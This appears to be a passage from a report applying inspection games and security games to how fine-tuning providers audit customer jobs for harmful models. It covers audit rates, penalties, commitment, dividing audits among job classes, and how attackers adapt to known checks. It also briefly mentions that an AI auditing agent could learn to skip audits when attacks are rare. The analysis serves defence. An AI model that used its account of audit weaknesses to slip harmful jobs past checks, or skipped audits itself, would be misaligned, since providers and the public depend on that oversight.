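Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then became inspectors, and the other half could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a thief. In half of the 30 rounds, the penalty for a caught thief was 6 points, and in the other half it was 25, so the thief's net loss was 1 point or 20. Some groups started with the low penalty and others with the high one.

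With these payoffs, game theory predicts that people steal half of the time under either penalty, while inspections fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty goes up. In the experiment, the higher penalty reduced inspections by less than predicted, and it reduced theft more than it reduced inspections. Rauhut and Junker explain this with limits on people's reasoning. They simulated players who misjudge how often others steal or inspect, and players whose decisions are partly random, and concluded that real people show both weaknesses. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern, probably from the same experiment, because the number and roles of the subjects match. It adds that people learned only slowly in these situations.

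A later experiment changed the inspectors' payoffs instead. In theory, a larger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave inspections unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 subjects. Theft fell, but inspectors also inspected more. In all these experiments, people responded to their own payoffs more than the theory predicts, and to their opponents' payoffs roughly in the predicted direction.

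This is fairly good news for a provider, since it suggests that penalties deter real people even without a commitment to keep auditing. However, the subjects played for small sums and learned after every round whether an inspector had checked them. A serious attacker has more reason to calculate but usually has less information to go on.

Theorists have also challenged the prediction. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced the two calculating players with two populations, typically 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, whose members copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, and average crime is the same whatever the penalty. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies. A high penalty brings crime so low at the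 bottom of the cycle that it usually dies out. A very light penalty also suppresses crime, and medium penalties suppress it least.

The surprising result for light penalties probably doesn't apply to providers. Ishikawa and Fontanari's light penalty takes away little more than the criminal's gain, so *L* is close to zero. Crime disappears in that case because all the inspectors end up inspecting, and their inspections never miss. If detection is imperfect, an attacker who loses nothing when caught still gains on average, even if the provider audits every job. A provider is also a single decision-maker, not a hundred inspectors who imitate each other.

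They also found that when there were very few inspectors and crime was rare at the start, the inspectors soon stopped inspecting and crime took over. A provider that cuts back its audits because they rarely find anything could cause the same outcome.

The problem can also arise inside an AI system. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. Stronger penalties make the solver more honest, which leaves the auditor with less reason to check. They added a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training, and it reduced made-up answers on programming tests by up to 52%. A provider that trained its own auditing agent by rewarding catches and penalizing effort might need a similar controller, or the agent could learn to skip audits when attacks are rare.

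### What commitment is worth

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, found that the inspector can break this cycle by announcing in advance how it will randomize. The other player can't respond by threatening to break the rules, because it has already promised to obey them. A customer who has accepted a provider's usage policy is in the same position. Theorists call the inspector's announcing its plan first "inspector leadership", and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider it a natural fit for inspection problems.

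If the provider commits to auditing slightly more than *p*\* of jobs, and attackers know it, would-be offenders stay away, as on the tram. The provider then suffers no damage and pays only for the audits, which cost *kp*\* per job. In the example, its loss falls from $8.90 to $1.78.

Commitment multiplies the loss by *g*/(*g* + *L*), which reduces it by a fraction *L*/(*g* + *L*), here four fifths. This fraction doesn't depend on the cost or accuracy of audits, as long as deterrence is possible. Commitment also makes penalties useful again, because when *L* rises, a committed provider can audit fewer jobs without attracting more attacks.

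At exactly *p*\*, an attacker does equally well by attacking or complying. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves the general version of this game and shows that the only stable outcome is that the inspected player complies, because otherwise the inspector could raise the rate by a tiny amount and make compliance the better choice. The paper credits Maschler with the basic observation and Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir (1991) with this argument. The inspected player is no worse off than without commitment. In this example, the attacker gets zero on average with or without it.

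So far, every customer has been a potential attacker. Suppose, more realistically, that would-be attackers submit only 50 of every 10,000 jobs, the rate assumed earlier for harmful jobs, and that an undetected attack does $1,000 of damage. Without commitment, audits pay for themselves only if at least 89 jobs in 10,000 are harmful, so the provider has no reason to audit. Every attack then succeeds, and the damage averages $5 per job. A commitment to audit 36% of all jobs would prevent that damage for $1.78 per job. Commitment may therefore matter most when attackers are fairly rare, because a provider that weighs each audit separately would not audit at all.

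If would-be attackers submitted fewer than 18 jobs in 10,000, the provider would lose less by ignoring them than by deterring them. That calculation depends on what the provider includes in *D*. Much of the damage from a harmful model falls on people outside the company, so a provider that counts only its own losses will audit too little.

A provider also has to estimate *g*, *L* and *d*, and errors that lead to too few audits cost far more than errors that lead to too many. Suppose each attack does $10,000 of damage and there are 50 would-be attackers in 10,000 jobs. If the provider audits slightly too few jobs to deter them, they all attack. It catches a fifth of them, and its total loss is about $42 per job. Auditing 50% of jobs, well above the 36% it needs, would cost $2.50 per job. The provider should also use the detection rate for the attack family that audits catch least often, not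 the average of 56.2%.

Like the tram company, a committed provider will be tempted to skip checks once they stop finding anything. Nuclear inspectors have some protection from this temptation. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) explains that the international community agrees on how often inspections take place, and the inspectors receive a budget to match. A provider could fix its audit budget as a share of all jobs and let a random number generator pick which jobs to audit. It should not judge the audit team by how many attackers it catches. Munich's treasurer may have made that mistake with ticket inspectors, because fines can't cover their cost if they succeed in making most passengers pay.

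Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, argue that an enforcer is sometimes better off not committing in advance to a level of investigation. In their model, an offender decides how much harm to do, and an investigation can undo part of it. An enforcer that commits to one level for all cases spends too much on minor ones. An enforcer that waits can match its effort to the harm, so offenders do less harm to avoid heavier investigation. Waiting is better when penalties are low, because the threat of investigation then has little effect on offenders.

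Leshem and Tabbach's argument works best for offences that everyone can see, such as an oil spill. A provider doesn't know how harmful a job is until it audits it, but its screen gives a rough indication. The provider can commit to a rule based on the screen, such as auditing every job marked as suspicious and a random share of the rest. Leshem and Tabbach assume that the enforcer can't make such conditional commitments. A provider that can make them gets some of the benefits of both approaches.

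### Choosing how strict an audit should be

False alarms complicate deterrence. Avenhaus shows that if inspections can wrongly accuse an honest country, and the inspector merely chooses whether to inspect, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. Full compliance becomes an equilibrium again under inspector leadership, where the inspector always inspects and announces beforehand how sensitive the test will be. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false alarm rate at which cheating stops being profitable. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, similarly find that when inspections are spread over time, announcing the procedure leads the inspected side to comply, under reasonable assumptions.

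A provider makes the same choice when it sets the risk score at which it flags a job. If attackers lose 4*g* when caught and the provider audits every job, any detection rate above 20% deters them, so the provider doesn't need the highest rate it can get. Auditing 44% of jobs with the adapted benchmark, which caught 45.3% of harmful jobs with no false positives, would deter attackers as effectively as auditing 36% with the full set of tools at a 1% false positive rate.

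If each audit again costs $5 and each false alarm costs $200 to review, the stricter standard of evidence costs $2.21 per job, compared with $2.49 for the other. It remains cheaper as long as its actual false positive rate is below about 0.3%. Tests on five harmless datasets can't establish that the rate is that low. More audits with fewer false alarms would also be fairer to honest customers.

### When attackers have little to lose

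The next table gives the share of jobs that a provider must audit to deter an attacker, and the cost per job if an audit costs $5. The 90% detection rate is an assumption about better audits in the future.

| Attacker's loss if caught | Share to audit if *d* = 56.2% | Cost per job | Share to audit if *d* = 90% | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot deter | – | cannot deter | – |
| 0.5*g* | cannot deter | – | 74% | $3.70 |
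| *g* | 89% | $4.45 | 56% | $2.78 |
| 4*g* | 36% | $1.78 | 22% | $1.11 |
| 9*g* | 18% | $0.89 | 11% | $0.56 |
| 19*g* | 9% | $0.44 | 6% | $0.28 |

At the current detection rate, deterring an attacker requires a loss of at least 0.78*g*. An attacker with a throwaway account may lose almost nothing. Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, which helps honest customers but leaves the attacker's loss close to zero unless Microsoft also acts against the account.

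Audits that can't deter attackers are still useful because they block some attacks. With 50 attacks in 10,000 jobs and $10,000 of damage from each, auditing every job would cost $5 per job and prevent about $28 of damage per job. But 44% of the attacks would get through, and a blocked attacker could open another account and try again.

The alternative is to raise *L*, most simply by keeping the fee for a flagged job. If the fee were $120, the average price of the jobs in the auditing study, this would deter only attackers who value a harmful model at less than about $154, even if the provider audited every job. Somebody planning a profitable fraud would probably risk losing the fee.

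Verifying identity can deter more because it makes a ban last. An attacker who needs a new identity for every attempt loses at least the price of that identity each time. But one who hijacks a real customer's account loses only the price of the stolen login, while the customer loses the account. Identity checks therefore also require good account security.

Customers who depend on the provider for other services have more to lose from a ban. A business that runs its email, databases and website with the same company would risk losing all of them by submitting a harmful job. Large cloud companies can therefore deter harmful jobs more easily than a company that sells only fine-tuning. But a wrongful ban from all services could ruin an honest business, so a provider would need strong evidence before imposing one.

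A deposit works for customers without such ties. The customer pays it before the first job and gets it back later unless the provider finds a harmful job. If an attacker would gain $1,000, a $4,000 deposit would let the provider deter them by auditing 36% of jobs. If human reviewers corrected most false alarms, so that only one audit in 1,000 wrongly cost an honest customer the deposit, honest customers would lose an average of about $1.42 per job. A bigger problem is that many students and small firms don't have $4,000 to set aside.

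In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki and colleagues studied how to choose penalties and inspections together. Their examples include hospitals that audit employees' access to patient records. The auditor commits to a random inspection plan and a level of punishment, and harsher punishment also hurts the auditor. If it didn't, the best plan would always be the harshest possible penalty and very few inspections. In 2015, the same group extended the model to several auditors who can each check only certain kinds of violation. Both versions are hard to solve exactly, so they developed algorithms that find nearly optimal plans.

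The inspection game gives a simple version of this trade-off. Assume that a false alarm costs an honest customer the same *L* that a caught attacker loses, and that the provider treats this as its own loss. The average cost per job is then

*p*\*(*k* + *fL*)

where *f* is the false positive rate. A higher *L* reduces *p*\* but makes each false alarm more harmful. After substituting the formula for *p*\*, it turns out that raising *L* reduces the total cost only if *g* is less than *k*/*f*. With $5 audits and a 1% false positive rate, the limit is $500. For attackers with more to gain than that, harsher penalties would hurt honest customers by more than they save in audits. If human review reduced wrongful penalties to one in 1,000 audits, the limit would be $5,000, ignoring the cost of the review. A provider should therefore improve its review of flagged jobs before it makes its penalties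 harsher.

### How far the comparison with arms control goes

Treaty inspectors and fine-tuning providers can't check everything thoroughly, the other side plans around their checks, and false accusations do real harm. The inspected side has also promised to follow rules and can't openly threaten to break them, which is why the inspector benefits from committing to an inspection strategy and announcing it first.

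The greatest difference is that a treaty inspector deals with a known country, which can't return under another name after being caught cheating. The country may face years of sanctions and distrust, so its *L* is large and lasting. A provider has to create *L* through identity checks, deposits or valuable accounts. Results from arms control therefore apply best to a provider's established business customers and worst to new accounts that paid with a prepaid card.

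Treaty inspectors also tend to know their detection rates better than fine-tuning providers do. Avenhaus and Krieger describe stores of spent nuclear fuel in sealed containers. If a store has 100 seals and somebody has broken one, an inspector who checks 50 seals at random has a 50% chance of checking the broken one. A provider has to estimate its detection rate from experiments on known attacks, and the estimate may be wrong for a new attack.

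In other ways, a provider has an easier task. It doesn't have to negotiate with customers over what it may inspect, and it already has the dataset and the finished model on its own computers. A failed attack also does it little harm, as long as the attacker doesn't keep trying until one succeeds. In arms control, even a violation that inspectors catch is bad for them, because it means the treaty failed to prevent cheating. Von Stengel notes that models of inspection usually count this as a loss for the inspector.

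Differences among the inspected parties cause problems in both fields. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that inspectors can set a target detection rate for one country by judging its gains and losses, but no single target suits several countries with different incentives. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to set one anyway, and the statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

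A provider's customers differ far more than countries do in what they stand to lose. Auditing 36% of all jobs deters attackers who would lose at least four times what they hope to gain. That group probably includes a firm that would lose its whole cloud account, and far fewer audits may be enough to deter it. A stranger with a throwaway account would attack even if the provider audited every job.

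## Dividing inspections among classes of jobs

A provider can audit some classes of jobs more often than others. A harmful version of its strongest model could do much more damage than a harmful version of a small one, so it makes sense to audit jobs that fine-tune the strongest model more often. But an attacker who learns this may switch to jobs that are audited less, so the provider has to allow for that when it divides its audits.

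Game theorists call this a security game. A defender has too few guards for all the targets, and an attacker learns how often each target is guarded and then picks one to attack. Sinha, Fang and colleagues trace the practical use of these games back to 2006 in *Stackelberg Security Games*. Since then, airport police, air marshals, coast guards and wildlife rangers have used them to plan checkpoints and patrols.

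### Job classes as targets

In a fine-tuning service, the targets are classes of jobs and the guards are deep audits. A provider can sort jobs by base model, training method and customer record, because it knows all three before auditing. Three base models, two training methods and three kinds of customer record would make 18 classes. The coverage of a class is the share of its jobs that receive a deep audit.

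In the standard game, the result of an attack depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether that target has a guard. Four numbers therefore describe each target: the defender's and the attacker's payoffs with a guard and without one. The game can easily include imperfect audits. If a missed attack does damage *D* and audits detect a share *d* of attacks, an attack on an audited job does *D*(1 − *d*) damage on average.

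Attackers can choose their base model and training method, but they can't easily change their customer record. A new customer can pass for an established one only by stealing an account or by submitting honest jobs for months. The provider should count this effort against what an attacker gains in that class, so established customers need fewer audits. A feature that anyone can change without effort is useless for this purpose. If a provider audited jobs less often when the uploaded file had a certain kind of name, attackers would rename their files.

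### Finding the best division

Suppose a provider has three equally large classes of jobs, on its strongest model, an older model and a small model, where a missed attack does 10, 6 and 2 units of damage respectively. An audit detects an attack 60% of the time, and the provider can audit a third of all jobs, so the three coverages can add up to at most 1. These figures are all assumptions, although 60% is close to the 56.2% that the auditing agent reached with its full set of tools. Also assume for now that the attacker gains what the provider loses, so the game is zero-sum.

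An attack on a class with coverage *c* does *D*(1 − *dc*) damage on average. The attacker picks the class where this is highest.

| How the provider divides its audits | Coverage (strongest, older, small) | Damage per attack (strongest, older, small) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 79%, 21%, 0% | 5.25, 5.25, 2.00 | 5.25 |
| All on the strongest model | 100%, 0%, 0% | 4.00, 6.00, 2.00 | 6.00 |
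| In proportion to damage | 56%, 33%, 11% | 6.67, 4.80, 1.87 | 6.67 |
| Equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 8.00, 4.80, 1.60 | 8.00 |

Dividing audits in proportion to damage does worse than putting them all on the strongest model, because it assigns 44% of the audits to two classes that the attacker has no reason to choose. The best division makes the strongest and older models equally attractive to attack. If the provider moved any audits from one to the other, the attacker would choose the class that had lost them.

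In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best division. It uses linear programs, which a computer can solve quickly because the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknown quantities. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each target, the defender finds the best plan among those that would make the attacker want to pick that target. The defender then keeps the best of these plans.

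The linear program for the strongest model minimizes 10 − 6*c*₁ while keeping it at least as large as 6 − 3.6*c*₂ and 2 − 1.2*c*₃, with coverages that sum to at most 1. The minimum is 5.25, and the program for the older model gives the same value. The program for the small model has no solution, because an attack on the strongest model is worth at least 4 even if the provider audits every job there, and an attack on the small model is never worth more than 2.

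With Christopher Kiekintveld as lead author, Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, found a faster method that needs no linear programs. It works whenever a guard on the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The method is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Rank the classes by what an attacker gains from an unaudited job. Here the gains are 10, 6 and 2.
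2. Audit the top class until it is no more attractive than the next one. Bringing the strongest model down from 10 to 6 takes coverage of 67%, which leaves 0.33 of the total.
3. Check whether the remaining audits could bring both classes down to the level of the third. They can't, because reaching 2 would take coverage of 133% for the strongest model and 111% for the older one.
4. Divide what is left so that the two classes stay equally attractive. Each percentage point of coverage lowers the gain by 0.06 for the strongest model and by 0.036 for the older one. The strongest model therefore gets another 12.5 points and the older one gets 20.8.

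In general, bringing the attacker's average gain in a class down to *x* takes coverage of

(gain if unaudited − *x*) / (gain if unaudited − average gain if audited)

The method also stops if any class reaches 100% coverage, since the provider can't make that class less attractive by auditing it more. It then gives the other classes just enough coverage to make them no more attractive than that one.

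Earlier methods were slow because they listed every possible way to assign the guards, about 17 trillion for 100 targets and 10 guards. Jain and colleagues worked with coverages, the probabilities that each target is guarded, and proved that some random schedule can always produce them if any guard can go to any target. In a test with 20 targets and 5 guards, a coverage-based linear program with some yes-or-no variables took 0.002 seconds, compared with 4.68 minutes for the fastest earlier method. A provider doesn't need a schedule, because it can draw a random number for each job and audit the job if the number falls below the coverage for its class.

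Scheduling becomes harder if auditors specialize. A provider might have only two people who can judge a dataset about proteins. Jain and colleagues have an extended version for such cases, in which each type of guard can cover only certain targets.

### When more audits stop helping

Without audits, the worst case in the example is 10. The provider assigns the first audits entirely to the strongest model, and each 0.1 of total coverage lowers the worst case by 0.6. Once the total passes 0.67, the provider has to protect two classes at once, and each 0.1 lowers the worst case by only about 0.23.

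When the audit rates total about 1.56, the provider audits every job on the strongest model and 56% of jobs on the older one. The worst case is then 4. It stays at 4 even if the provider audits every job, because audits miss 40% of attacks on the strongest model and auditing other classes doesn't change that.

From there, only better detection helps within this game. If audits caught 90% of attacks, the same number of audits would bring the worst case down to 2.25. A provider in this position should spend any extra money on deeper audits of its strongest model's jobs, such as the pooled audits that Egler and colleagues tested. It could also change the game by letting only customers it knows well fine-tune that model, much as Microsoft does with its private preview of GPT-5.

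The provider can reach this limit with fewer audits if the dangerous class is small. With three equal classes, it has to audit 52% of all jobs. If the strongest model accounts for 10% of jobs, the older model for 30% and the small model for 60%, it has to audit only 27%. The share of jobs audited within each class is the same as before, but the strongest model, whose jobs are all audited, now has fewer of them.

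The best division leaves the small model with no audits, which most providers would hesitate to do. In the game this is correct, because an unchecked attack there does 2 units of damage and the attacker can do more elsewhere. In practice, the provider would never find out if its estimate of 2 was wrong. Keeping 5% coverage on the small model would raise the worst case from 5.25 to 5.36, a small increase in exchange for some information about the jobs in that class.

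### Attackers with something to lose

Zero-sum games leave out penalties. If a caught attacker loses an account or a deposit, the provider doesn't necessarily gain the same amount, and the attacker may not prefer the class of jobs where an attack would do the most damage.

Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. The attacker gains 1, 2, 4 or 10, respectively, from hitting each target unguarded, and loses 1, 4, 4 or 5 if a guard is there. The best coverages are 50%, 33%, 50% and about 67%, which make the attacker's average gain zero at every target. The target worth 1 gets as much coverage as the target worth 4 because, at both, the attacker's possible loss equals the possible gain. The earlier deterrence formula, *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*)), gives the same coverages if guards never miss an attacker.

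Suppose that attackers in the three-class example still gain 10, 6 or 2 from a missed attack, but also lose 10 whenever the provider catches them. Deterring them completely would require auditing 83%, 63% and 28% of jobs in the three classes, or 58% of all jobs. If the provider can audit only a third of all jobs, the equalizing method covers 63% of jobs on the strongest model, 37% on the older one and none on the small one. An attack on either of the first two is then worth an average of 2.44 to the attacker.

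The provider, however, would prefer an attack on the older model. It loses an average of 4.67 from an attack on that model and 6.22 from an attack on the strongest. Most research on security games assumes that an attacker with two equally good options picks the one the defender prefers. The usual justification is that a tiny change to the plan would make the attacker strictly prefer that option, as in the inspection game. Here the provider could move one percentage point of coverage from the older model to the strongest. The attacker would then prefer the older model, and the provider would lose 4.70, only slightly more than 4.67.

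That works against an attacker who calculates perfectly. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) examine how much the best plan depends on that perfect calculation. They call a leader's commitment unstable if the other player has another response that is equally good for them but worse for the leader. They prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the best commitment either involves no randomness or is unstable. The difference in the leader's payoff between the two responses is also unlikely to be tiny.

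Their theorem doesn't strictly apply to security games, because it treats every entry in the payoff table as a separate random number, and many entries in a security game are the same by design. But the example with penalties is unstable in their sense, so a provider can't ignore the problem. Zero-sum games avoid it, because any two responses that give the attacker the same payoff also give the defender the same payoff.

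A provider can protect itself by accepting a slightly higher expected loss. If it moves 4.6 points of coverage to the strongest model instead of one point, the attacker gains one unit more by attacking the older model than the strongest, and would have to misjudge the odds badly to choose the strongest. This raises the provider's loss from 4.67 to 4.83. A more cautious provider could use the zero-sum division of 79% and 21%, which limits the average damage of an attack to 5.25 regardless of what attackers want, know or stand to lose. That seems the better choice for a provider that knows little about its attackers, because the added loss is small compared with the damage that could result from a wrong guess about their motives.

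### Imperfect attackers and wrong estimates

Rahman and colleagues tested how much attackers' mistakes matter in a related game, where a defender places decoys in a computer network. They compared the standard plan, which assumes a perfect attacker, with a plan that assumes "quantal response", in which an attacker is more likely to pick targets of higher value but no choice is certain. A single parameter sets how close the attacker comes to always picking the best target.

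Simulations on four versions of the game varied both the parameter that the defender assumed and the attacker's true parameter. The quantal plan did better than the standard plan in all 144 combinations, even when the defender's assumption was far off. The two plans put decoys in nearly the same places. The standard plan did worse because it made several targets equally attractive to the attacker and depended on the attacker choosing the one that suited the defender.

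The benefit varied widely. In one version, the standard plan was expected to lose 76.9 points and lost about 77.4. In another, it was expected to lose 63 and lost about 80, because some of the nine tied targets were much worse for the defender than others. Across 25 other settings, the quantal plan's advantage ranged from 46% to 175%. Against attackers who nearly always chose the single best target, the quantal plan did slightly worse. All the attackers were simulated, and both networks used the same eight software vulnerabilities, so the results show that ties can add substantially to a defender's losses, but not how much they would add for a fine-tuning provider.

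In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes can only help the provider, so the provider's own mistakes are more worrying. Suppose the provider estimates that an attack on the older model does 6 units of damage, and chooses coverages of 79% and 21%. If the attack really does 9 units, the provider's worst case is 7.88, when it could have been 6.63. If the attack does 3 units, the worst case is still 5.25, when it could have been 4. An error of 3 units in either direction therefore makes the worst case about 1.25 units higher than it could have been.

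If a provider overestimates detection and its audits catch only 30% of attacks on the strongest model, the worst case rises from 5.25 to 7.63. Had it known the true rate, it could have reduced the worst case only to 7, by auditing every job on that model. Most of the extra damage therefore comes from the poor audits, and the rest from dividing them badly. A provider unsure of its numbers will usually gain more from testing and improving its audits than from refining its damage estimates, although it needs rough estimates of both detection and damage.

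### Auditing customers by what they declare

A provider might also ask customers what a job is for and adjust its checks accordingly. For example, it could relax its data screen for customers who, like Ayala's organization, say they are training a classifier, but attackers would then have a reason to say the same.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for welfare benefits, loans and tax relief. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US programme that pays only people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. Each applicant has a true type but may declare a different one, and the payment depends on the declared type. An auditor commits to an audit rate for each declared type, and anyone caught making a false declaration pays a penalty.

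If a declaration pays *pay*, carries a penalty *pen* and faces an audit rate *p*, making it falsely is worth *pay* − *p* × *pen* on average. As in a security game, the auditor sets the rates so that all the tempting lies are worth about the same amount, *u*:

*p* = (*pay* − *u*) / *pen*

People whose honest declaration yields more than *u* tell the truth, and everybody else lies. Declarations that yield less than *u* need no audits, because nobody gains by making them falsely. Das and colleagues also audit all but one of the remaining declarations very slightly more often than the formula requires. Anyone who lies will then choose the exception, which the auditor has picked as the least harmful false declaration.

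In one of their simulations, three declarations pay 1, 2 and 3, with penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. For everyone to declare honestly, *u* has to be just below 1, the payment for the lowest declaration. The formula then gives audit rates of zero for the lowest declaration, just over 29% for the middle one and just over 44% for the highest.

The audit rate has to be just over the threshold because Das and colleagues, unlike most researchers on security games, assume that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the auditor. In an example with two types, the auditor's payoff is close to 1.88 if the audit rate is slightly above 25%, but only 0.25 if it is exactly 25%, because people with the lower type then start to lie. There is no best rate, since the auditor can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25%. A real provider doesn't know exactly where the threshold is, so it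 should audit at a rate well above it.

Their audits detect every lie, and they leave imperfect audits to future work. If audits detect a lie only with probability *d*, the simplest correction is to replace *pen* with *d* × *pen*. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the required audit rates in the example rise from 29% to 51% and from 44% to 79%. They also find that a larger penalty can't hurt the auditor, because their audits never flag an honest person, but it can when audits produce false alarms.

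#### When the number of audits is fixed

So far, the auditor can carry out any number of audits at a fixed price each. Das and colleagues also study an auditor with a limited number. If too many people claim the highest type, each of them faces a lower chance of an audit, which encourages more people to claim it. To prevent this, the number of audits has to exceed

number of people × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / highest penalty

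In the example, that level is 22% of all applicants. Below this level, it is an equilibrium for everybody to claim the highest type under any audit plan, and the auditor can do no better than use all its audits on people who make that claim.

A fine-tuning provider probably needs far fewer audits, because most of its customers would tell the truth even if they could gain by lying. But if the provider offers a valuable benefit to anyone who declares a medical purpose, and many customers take it up, a fixed number of audits will cover a smaller share of the declarations each month. The provider should either audit a fixed share of these declarations or limit how many it accepts.

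#### Adjusting the rates and learning from experience

An auditor could also wait to see how many people make each declaration before setting the rates. Das and colleagues show that waiting brings no gain when each audit has a fixed price and penalties rise no faster than in proportion to payments. For example, if one declaration pays twice as much as another, its penalty must be at most twice as large. Any penalty that is a fixed sum plus a multiple of the payment meets this condition. A provider with such penalties can publish its rates in advance and not change them. An auditor with a fixed number of audits can't do this, because fixed rates might require more audits than it can carry out.

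The result depends on there being so many people that no one person's declaration changes the overall numbers. That is a reasonable assumption for a welfare agency, but less so for a service with a few hundred customers.

If the auditor doesn't know how common each type is, and the mix changes over time, it can learn from experience. Das and colleagues' learning algorithm starts with a short list of candidate plans, at most a few times *m*² for *m* types. In each round it picks one at random, favouring those that have done well before. Its regret is the difference between what the best single plan would have earned over all the rounds and what the algorithm earned. After *T* rounds with *n* people, the regret grows no faster than

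*n* × √(*T* × *m*² × log *m*)

Total regret therefore keeps growing, but the average per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. That is slow for a provider that changes its rates once a week. Going from one year to ten would reduce the guaranteed bound on average regret by about two thirds. Doubling the number of types from 5 to 10 would multiply the bound by about 2.4.

A more serious obstacle is that the algorithm needs to know how well each round went. A welfare agency could estimate this by checking a sample of old claims thoroughly. A fine-tuning provider often doesn't know about the attacks it missed, so a week with no detected attacks could mean that the plan worked or that it failed completely.

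In their simulations, Das and colleagues also divided the same population into anywhere from 2 to 200 types. The auditor's results improved quickly at first, but changed little once the division was moderately fine. A provider may therefore not need many job classes, and there is a reason to keep the number small, since each new class needs its own estimates of damage and detection.

### Evidence from airports and trains

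Security games have been in practical use for almost twenty years, and Los Angeles International Airport was the first well-known case. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes software that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints there since August 2007 and dog patrols since November 2007. The police had to decide which roads and terminals to cover without knowing whether they faced smugglers, other criminals or terrorists, so the software allowed for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability.

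Before they had the software, the police alternated their checkpoints, so one that was active one day was inactive the next. The software drew each schedule at random and gave more weight to more valuable targets. Over two weeks, one checkpoint's share of use during a particular shift rose from 5% to 24%, and another's from zero to 14%.

Pita and colleagues compared these schedules with schedules that gave every option the same probability. In simulations, three dog teams on the software's schedule scored higher than six teams on the equal-probability schedule. The simulations used the same payoffs the software had planned with, so its schedule could hardly have scored lower with equal numbers of teams. Scoring higher with half as many teams is more impressive, but the result still depends on payoffs that nobody had checked against real attacks.

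There is less evidence from the airport. The police liked the software, partly because it saved them the work of writing schedules. They also made several arrests at its checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedules may not have caused the arrests. Arrests, like ticket fines in Munich, are also a poor measure of deterrence.

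Their practical lessons may be more useful to a provider than their results. Officers sometimes had information that the software lacked, so they could require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time. Doing this too often could undo the randomization, so the software warned them when they forced an unlikely choice or ruled out a likely one. Officers also preferred a dog patrol schedule that left them some freedom over a very detailed one. A provider could similarly let its staff add audits when they have a specific suspicion, but make it harder to cancel a randomly selected audit.

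The Los Angeles Metro had a problem much like the tram company's. It had no ticket gates, about 300,000 riders a day, and an estimated $5.6 million in losses from fare evasion. *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, by Jiang, Yin and colleagues, describes the Sheriff's Department's trial of randomized inspection schedules from a system called TRUSTS. Officers often missed the next train on their schedule because they had to stop to write a citation, make an arrest or deal with an emergency. Many then abandoned the rest of the schedule because it no longer made sense.

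Jiang and colleagues responded with schedules that tell officers what to do after an interruption. In their numerical experiments, even a small chance of interruption greatly reduced the quality of the original schedules, and the new ones did much better. The researchers don't report whether fare evasion fell in practice.

Serious incidents and other interruptions can also keep audit teams from finishing their planned audits. If a provider planned the best division in the three-class example but completed only 80% of its audits in each class, its worst case would rise from 5.25 to 6.2. The provider would do better to plan for the number of audits it can complete in a week with interruptions, or to move the remaining audits to the strongest model when staff are short.

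Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, and cite two cost-benefit studies from 2020. Such savings can come from doing the same work with fewer patrols, so they don't show that attackers stayed away. Deterrence of terrorism is hard to measure because attacks are so rare. Fare evasion would be a much better test, since it happens every day and inspectors can count it.

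Kim and colleagues propose three uses of security games in AI safety. A developer could use them to decide which human feedback to audit when some people who rate a model's answers may be trying to corrupt it. An auditing organization could use them to divide its reviewers among subjects such as medicine, law and programming. A company with several models could use them to decide which model should handle which task, given that attackers will look for tasks assigned to a weak model.

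Auditing feedback is the closest of these to auditing fine-tuning jobs, because in both cases an outsider supplies training data and may know something about the checks. However, a dishonest rater corrupts a small part of a model that many people will use, while a fine-tuning customer supplies a whole dataset and gets a private model. A provider can therefore treat each job as a separate target, but a developer auditing feedback has to work out how much harm a few bad ratings could do when mixed with thousands of good ones. Kim and colleagues list estimating this harm among the main unsolved problems, along with raters who work together and data that changes over time.

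Their paper is a proposal with no experiments, but they call for testbeds where researchers could try the idea. A fine-tuning provider could run such a test fairly cheaply by paying testers to get harmful jobs past its audits. It could tell half of them that it audits all classes equally and the other half that it uses the best division of audits among classes, then compare how much damage each group's successful jobs could have done.

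## Choosing which checks to run when attackers adapt

Once a provider has picked a job to audit, it has to choose which checks to run. An agent could read the dataset, question the finished model or examine the changes in the weights, and each of these checks misses different attacks. An attacker who knows which check to expect will choose an attack that the check usually misses. A provider that can't run every check can choose among them at random, but this helps only under certain conditions.

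### A table of detection rates
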